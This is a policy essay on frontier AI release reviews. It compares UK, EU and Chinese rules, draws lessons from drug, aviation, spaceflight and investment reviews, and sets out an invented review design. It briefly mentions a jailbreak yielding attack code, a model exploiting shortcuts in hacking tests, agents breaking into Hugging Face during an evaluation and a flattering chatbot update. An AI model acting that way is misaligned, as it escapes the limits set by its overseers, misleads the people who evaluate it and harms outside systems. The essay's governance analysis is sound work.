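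The British government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December. The closest thing to one was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers tabled on October 19. Two opinion pieces differ widely on how far it reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost control of an AI agent.

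Smith wanted more parliamentary scrutiny, and Miller's company monitors AI agents, so each had a reason to stress one side. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* supports the narrower reading, that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. It adds that secondary legislation and a consultation would follow, so many details were still undecided. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Under either account, Britain could not keep an ordinary consumer chatbot off the market for being dangerous.

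In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt deployment. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator could pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers don't have to introduce the bill.

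Burnham's tone changed on November 30, when he told MPs of a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne chairs the committee that had called for the bill.

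The prime minister responded with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He hoped to turn them into an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked companies to cooperate with the institute on testing. The document did not mention a frontier AI bill.

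The new committee could make collective agreement easier, because the person who settles disputes between departments will take part from the start. It could also slow decisions, because they would have to wait for him and he is very busy.

Until Parliament acts, British testers depend on companies and the US government for access to frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October that the institute had resumed tests of frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration blocked access for testers outside the United States. A British law could require an American company to hand over a model as a condition of selling it in Britain, but the company would be in a difficult position if the US government forbade it to do so.

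### China's joint rules

Chinese ministries can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature. When a subject falls under several ministries, they normally issue the rule together, so each must agree to the text. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content, leads on generative AI. It shares its staff with a Communist Party office, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator. Disputes can go up to the State Council, China's cabinet, or to the Party leadership.

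On April 11, 2023, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI under its own name. The final version, published in July, was considerably milder and had six other signatories: the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Measures by seven bodies, July 2023 |
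|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI to serve the public in China | Providers of services to the public in China; research and internal use excluded |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Unlawful output | Provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider must correct the problem and report it; no three-month deadline |
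| Users' real identities | Provider must verify them | Requirement removed |
| Security assessment before release | All public services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Penalties under existing laws |

Some duties in the original draft were nearly impossible to meet. Nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, so a developer that followed the draft literally could not have launched a chatbot. Dropping that duty made the rule workable. Excluding research and internal use gave up more protection, because an unreleased model can also do damage.

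Several of the new signatories are responsible for economic growth and technology, and the final text places much more emphasis on encouraging innovation. The timing is consistent with these agencies having persuaded the CAC to weaken the measure, but companies and academics had also sent comments, and China's economy was weak that summer. The ministries don't publish their exchanges, so it is unclear who asked for which change.

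### Assessment and filing before release

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public usually goes through these steps:

1. It assesses the security of its training data, its model and the answers the model gives.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its lists of banned keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the material, may test the service themselves, and pass the case to the national CAC.
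4. The CAC accepts the filing, and the company can open the service.

China's procedure for generative AI services is called "filing" in translation, but in practice it works as an approval. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31, after officials had cleared it. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 302 generative AI services. It doesn't publish a list of refusals, so readers can't judge from that number how strict the check is.

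The tests mostly concern content. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the political system, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

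Those pass rates would be too lenient for severe risks. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or false advertising, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon once in 1,000 attempts would be a serious danger. The standard mentions deception, self-replication and help with weapons as long-term concerns but sets no pass mark for them.

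Chinese authorities have since paid more attention to severe risks. A voluntary, government-backed governance framework from September 2025 covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to monitor and assess AI risks more closely, but it creates no separate approval process for models with dangerous capabilities. Officials can use the filing requirement to stop a public service, but they designed it to control information.

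### Who can stop a release

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal vetoes over a new binding law or rule | Commission (by not proposing it), Parliament, Council | Cabinet, Commons; the Lords can delay | Each ministry that must sign; the State Council and Party leadership above them |
| If officials can't agree on a new rule | Existing law continues | No frontier AI law | Existing rules continue |
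| If officials do nothing about a finished model | Developer may release it | Developer may release it | A public chatbot normally has to wait |
| Who can stop a release | Commission, after initial evidence of a breach | Nobody under a law specific to frontier AI | CAC |
| Main concern | Systemic risks, including severe ones | Severe risks, through voluntary tests | Content and social stability |

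The EU's 27 governments and its parliament agreed on an AI law, while Britain, which has fewer formal vetoes, has none. This is consistent with veto-player theory, which concerns how easily reviewers can stop a proposal. British ministers never put one forward for Parliament to consider.

The EU's many vetoes slowed it down. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the first day it could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. China's measures took effect about four months after the first draft. A Chinese rule can change just as quickly, whereas a European government that wanted to abolish the duties would have to persuade the same institutions that adopted them.

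Companies also hold back releases without being ordered to. Smith cites GovAI research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, yet releases were held back there too, so the AI Act can't explain all of the EU figure. Data-protection law and ordinary commercial choices probably explain part of it. The percentages don't show whether the delayed models were dangerous.

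China could probably add a check on severe risks faster than the EU or Britain, because it would only have to put new tests into an approval that developers already need. The European Commission can already test a model for such risks, but it has to notice the danger before customers have the model. Britain would have to pass a law before it could add such a check.

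## Designing a review: deadlines, appeals and independence

Nobody has yet compared AI reviews of different designs, so the best evidence on how to set one up comes from older reviews of drugs, chemicals, aircraft, spacecraft and foreign investments. Investigators documented in detail how several of these reviews failed. The comparison is loose, because an approved drug stays the same for decades while an AI company may replace its leading model within weeks.

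### The default outcome

When reviewers miss a deadline, the default rule determines what happens. Until 2016, American manufacturers could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency intervened. Congress then required the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before production could begin. The agency still has 90 days, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency met that deadline in fewer than one case in ten. The change shifted the burden of slow reviews from the public to manufacturers and to customers waiting for a chemical that may be safer than the one it replaces.

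The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both defaults. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but it may start testing one on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects. The difference is sensible because a trial exposes a small number of closely watched volunteers and doctors can stop it.

An AI company could similarly base the default on whether it can undo the decision. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that made its chatbot flatter users, so silence from reviewers might reasonably count as consent to a minor update. Nobody can recall model weights once the public has downloaded them, so silence should count as refusal when the company proposes to release weights publicly.

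The default also determines who has the burden of proof. In January 2003, foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and managers refused engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The board thought managers should have to prove that a flight was safe. For AI, that burden would be heavy because no finite set of tests proves a model safe, so a company that adopts it has to specify how much evidence is enough.

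### Who must agree

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It separates the power to ask for more scrutiny from the power to refuse. The Treasury chairs the committee, which has nine voting members. A single member who believes a purchase threatens national security can move it from an initial review to a full investigation, but only the president can prohibit it.

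A release review could work the same way. The team that tests for biological dangers could demand another week of tests but could not stop the launch alone. The drawback is that every reviewer could then delay a launch, and some would use that power to bargain for something else.

NASA's Space Shuttle Program could waive its own technical requirements. Of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended that only a separate engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, be able to grant waivers.

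This design is narrower than giving a safety official a veto over everything. In an AI company, a release would need the official's agreement only if it fell short of the safety framework. But an official who isn't responsible for the schedule loses nothing by refusing, and may refuse too often.

Consultation can work if advisers are willing to resign when their advice is ignored. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a police trial of Taser-armed drones, but the chief executive soon announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. A board can use mass resignation only once, and it works best when the members have other jobs.

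### Deadlines

Deadlines stop a reviewer from blocking a decision by waiting. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay the FDA fees, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency aimed to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for especially important drugs.

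Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether faster reviews had made drugs less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, compared with 3% of the others.

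The FDA could not reproduce these figures. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The researchers published a correction that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% had later safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

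The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A gap that large is unlikely to be pure chance, but reclassifying four or five drugs could change it considerably.

Difficult cases could also explain this. If FDA staff approve plainly safe drugs early and argue over doubtful ones until the last week, the late approvals will have more safety problems even if nobody rushed. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) re-examined the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, with data from a longer period and more measures of harm. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the final stage of review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing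 risks.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and his co-authors Schick and Lanthier disputed this study too. They corrected what they considered clear errors, added factors they thought Carpenter's team had wrongly left out, and found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Both sides were defending earlier work. The evidence gives designers reason to worry about the last days of a review, but is too weak to predict how much harm a given deadline would do.

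Reviewers might still rush approvals without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more adverse effects. December accounts for about 20% of approvals, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the FDA replied that almost 40% of its approvals had fallen in December before the 1992 law and that they had since become more spread out. If so, formal deadlines may have reduced the year-end rush while creating another before the deadlines themselves.

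The researchers suggest different remedies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn wanted the FDA to rely more on extra staff and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* explains that Cohen and colleagues propose either spreading approvals more evenly or using a "holding tank", in which some drugs from busy periods get another review before final approval. An AI company could easily adopt the holding tank. People who had not worked on the first review would spend two or three days checking any model approved in the last two days of a review or in the same week as a rival's launch.

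### Appeals

An appeal moves a decision away from a reviewer who is stuck or mistaken. CFIUS has a timetable for moving disputes upward:

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Member agencies | 45 | 45 |
| Investigation, if needed | Member agencies, with more senior officials signing off | 45 | 90 |
| Extension, in extraordinary circumstances | Member agencies | 15 | 105 |
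| Decision, if the committee refers the case | President | 15 | 120 |

If the committee can't agree on a recommendation, it must send the case to the president. An unresolved export-licence dispute also moves up, but an official who loses at one level must appeal to take it to the next.

The 120-day limit is not firm, because when the committee needs more time, the parties often withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. In 2022, they withdrew 88 of 286 notices and refiled 68 of the 88. Companies agree to this because the likely alternative is a referral to the president, who may say no. An AI company's launch team could face the same pressure to refile, so a designer who wants a firm limit should count the days from the first filing.

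An appeal to a political leader guarantees a decision, but the leader may not understand the evidence any better than the people who disagreed. In December 2024, CFIUS failed to agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, so the decision went to President Biden, who blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025. President Trump allowed a revised version that June. The new terms gave the government more control over the company, but the change of president surely mattered too.

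NASA had a better-informed appeal in 2006. Its chief engineer and its head of safety recorded a "no-go" for the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried about foam. Administrator Michael Griffin, an engineer, heard their reasons and overruled them. They did not take the matter further, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who had objected and why, and who had accepted the risk.

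Testers who find a danger need the right to appeal as much as the launch team does. If only the launch team can appeal, testers have no way to reverse a close decision that initially goes against them.

### Separating testing from the release decision

Boeing's 737 MAX is the standard example of what can go wrong when a company helps certify its own product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work. Boeing pays these employees, and the FAA relies on them to report problems.

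Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

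Full separation would have been expensive. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than any official. AI companies can similarly argue that their own staff know a model best, because they have worked with it for months before an outsider first sees it.

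A cheaper option is to let the company's experts run the tests but have them report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. NASA failed to do even this, because the official who ran a pre-launch safety assessment for headquarters also advised the shuttle's managers on safety and so was assessing his own work.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of GovAI adapts an approach common in banking. In this approach, researchers and product teams are responsible for the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of management. The EU's code of practice asks developers to divide responsibility in a similar way, including by having someone give the board assurance that the process works.

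In a company with three lines of defence, risk specialists could catch a product team that skipped a biology test, and auditors could find the gap later if the specialists missed it. But each group can also become careless because it relies on the others. Wells Fargo had all three lines when its staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2020 a federal regulator charged several former executives over the scandal, including the bank's chief auditor.

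### Budget, tenure and access to the board

A tester who is independent in name may still depend on the launch team for funding. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and much of the safety staff's funding still came from the programmes they oversaw. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same arrangement and reported that safety staff had largely stayed silent during Columbia's last flight.

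The board wanted NASA's headquarters to fund the new engineering authority directly. NASA set up the authority, and by 2006 had replaced it with separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their funding does not come from the programmes they check, and they can take a disagreement as far as the administrator.

Better funding did not remove the pressure. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the space station. NASA published an investigation of the flight in February 2026, and Administrator Jared Isaacman conceded that the agency had let its wish for two providers of crew transport influence engineering decisions. According to Aerospace America, he found the failures of decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware failures. The technical authorities' role is unclear. On the most dangerous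 decision, NASA did choose the cautious option and brought the capsule home empty.

Even a regulator with a veto depends on whoever sets its budget. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, affecting more than one employee in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical article. The FDA can still refuse a drug, but it needs enough staff to review applications.

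Job security matters for similar reasons. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing reorganised the unit whose employees act on behalf of the FAA. An expert panel reported in 2024 that the change had made interference less easy, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. An AI company could have its board set the head of testing's pay and approve any decision to dismiss them, though this would also make a mediocre head of testing harder to remove.

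Reviewers also need to reach directors without an executive summarising their findings first. During Columbia's flight, engineers spent 40 minutes presenting their damage assessment to one group. The managers in charge of the mission then discussed it for three minutes. An estimate that the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces in the test data appeared at the very bottom of one slide. An executive could easily have read that slide without realising that lives were at risk.

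In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors could give an AI company's board a more accurate picture of its risks. He concedes that they add friction, that management can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. The last condition is hard to meet, because an auditor whose experience is in expense claims won't notice that a hacking test gave the model broken tools. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors. Nasdaq, which lists Google's parent company Alphabet, proposed such a requirement in 2013 but withdrew it.

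An ethics board raises the same issues of money and authority. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier ask who should sit on the board, whether it should be part of the company, whether its decisions should bind management, and what resources it needs. For a release review, staff and the authority to bind management probably matter most.

### Publishing findings and dissents

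Companies tend to leave out the worst parts of an unfavorable review when they describe it. In a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared companies' announcements with 61 letters in which the FDA had declined to approve their drugs. In 11 cases the company announced nothing. The announcements covered only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

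In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 such letters for drugs it had since approved, so readers still could not see why other applications had failed. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills quotes the FDA's claim that the public now had "significantly greater insight" into its decisions. The consumer group CSPI (2026) reviewed the agency's record through 38 expert interviews and 115 journal articles, and noted that the FDA has long been criticized for inadequate transparency about its decisions.

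For AI, this is a reason to publish the testers' own summary alongside the company's system card. METR's agreement with Anthropic already comes close to this. Reviewers would still need to withhold working attacks.

Publishing dissents by name is harder to judge. It rewards reviewers who were right and gives executives a reason to take objections seriously. But it could also make junior testers keep quiet, or make cautious ones object to everything to avoid blame. A company could name dissenting directors and senior officials but not junior staff.

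### Protecting staff who report a bypass

A review does nothing if managers skip it and nobody reports them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some people who worked on Starliner later described similar conditions at NASA. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* relays accounts of yelling in meetings and colleagues berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted.

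Employees' fear of retaliation is reasonable. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined large corporate frauds in the United States. In 82% of the cases where a named employee exposed the fraud, the employee was fired, left under pressure or had their job significantly changed. Employees exposed about 41% of frauds in health care, where the law can give them a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards matter as well as protection from dismissal.

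California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing severe AI risks. Large developers must offer them an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors at least once a quarter. A company can launch a model long before the next quarter ends, so a report that someone has bypassed a release review should reach a director within a day, and the launch should wait until an auditor has investigated. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor also needs a short deadline.

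### A worked design

Suppose that early tests suggest a new model may have crossed its developer's capability threshold for hacking. In the following invented design, six parties have a role:

- **Head of testing:** runs the company's tests. The board sets this person's budget and pay and must approve any dismissal.
- **Outside evaluator:** tests the model at the same time, with the same access, under a two-year contract with the board.
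- **Launch lead:** writes the safety case for the release.
- **Chief executive and safety officer:** must both agree before a release.
- **Safety committee:** three independent directors with their own technical adviser, who decide appeals by majority vote.
- **Internal audit:** confirms that every step took place and can hold a launch for up to three days after a report of a bypass.

The clock starts when the head of testing confirms that the model is final and that both groups of testers have full access.

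| Step | Days allowed | Running total | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and outside tests, in parallel | 14 | 14 | Model stays unreleased |
| One extension, if either group of testers asks | 7 | 21 | Tests end on day 14 |
| Safety case, with testers' written replies | 5 | 26 | Model stays unreleased |
| Decision by chief executive and safety officer | 3 | 29 | Counts as a refusal |
| Time to appeal | 2 | 31 | Decision stands |
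| Ruling by the safety committee | 7 | 38 | Model stays unreleased |

The launch lead, the chief executive, the safety officer and either group of testers can appeal. A "preview" for selected customers counts as a release. A change to the threshold or the procedure applies only to later models, so nobody can rewrite the rules for a model under review.

On the day of a release, the company publishes both groups' findings, the decision and any dissent by a senior official, leaving out details that would help attackers. After a refusal, it has 30 days to publish the same information.

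In one case, the evidence is clear. On day 6 the outside evaluator finds a jailbreak that makes the model write working attack code in 46 of 50 attempts. The company's testers reproduce it the next day. They also try it on the model already on sale, where it works in 3 of 50 attempts, so the new model adds to the danger.

Nobody disputes the result, and the launch lead's team builds a better filter by day 14. The evaluator asks for the extension to test it. The jailbreak fails in all 300 further attempts, though its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, and a week of searching finds no other serious weakness. The safety case arrives on day 26. The chief executive and the safety officer approve it on day 29, nobody appeals, and the company releases the model with a much better safeguard on day 31.

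**With disputed evidence.** This time the threshold is success on 20 of 40 hard hacking tasks. The company's testers count 15 successes and the evaluator counts 24, because they disagree about nine tasks in which the model used an unintended shortcut. The testers call the shortcut a flaw in the test, while the evaluator replies that real attackers use shortcuts too.

During the extension they close the shortcut and run the nine tasks again. The model completes four, for a total of 19 out of 40, or 47.5%. That is just below the threshold, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be between about 32% and 63%. The framework treats a model as over the threshold unless the tests rule that out, so the model needs the stricter safeguards, which aren't ready.

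On day 29 the safety officer refuses to approve the launch, and on day 31 the chief executive appeals. The directors question both groups of testers without management in the room. On day 38 they vote two to one to let 200 vetted companies use the model for defensive work, with monitoring, and to hold back the general release until the safeguards pass. The dissenting director thinks even 200 companies are too many to monitor, and the company publishes her reasons.

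The design could still fail. If the early tests miss the danger, the clock never starts. The head of testing could check for this by sending the evaluator a few models that passed, but the evaluator could easily miss the same danger. Testers may also leave their hardest work until day 13, as FDA reviewers may have done before their deadlines.

Testing a model can cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Models as capable as these therefore need strict isolation before testing starts, which a release review can't provide.

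The chief executive could also appeal every refusal until the directors tire of disagreeing. A 38-day review takes up more than three-quarters of the seven weeks or so for which a leading model typically stays ahead, and the chief executive would raise this at every appeal. The directors might grant limited releases to more and more customers, each time by a vote that followed the rules.
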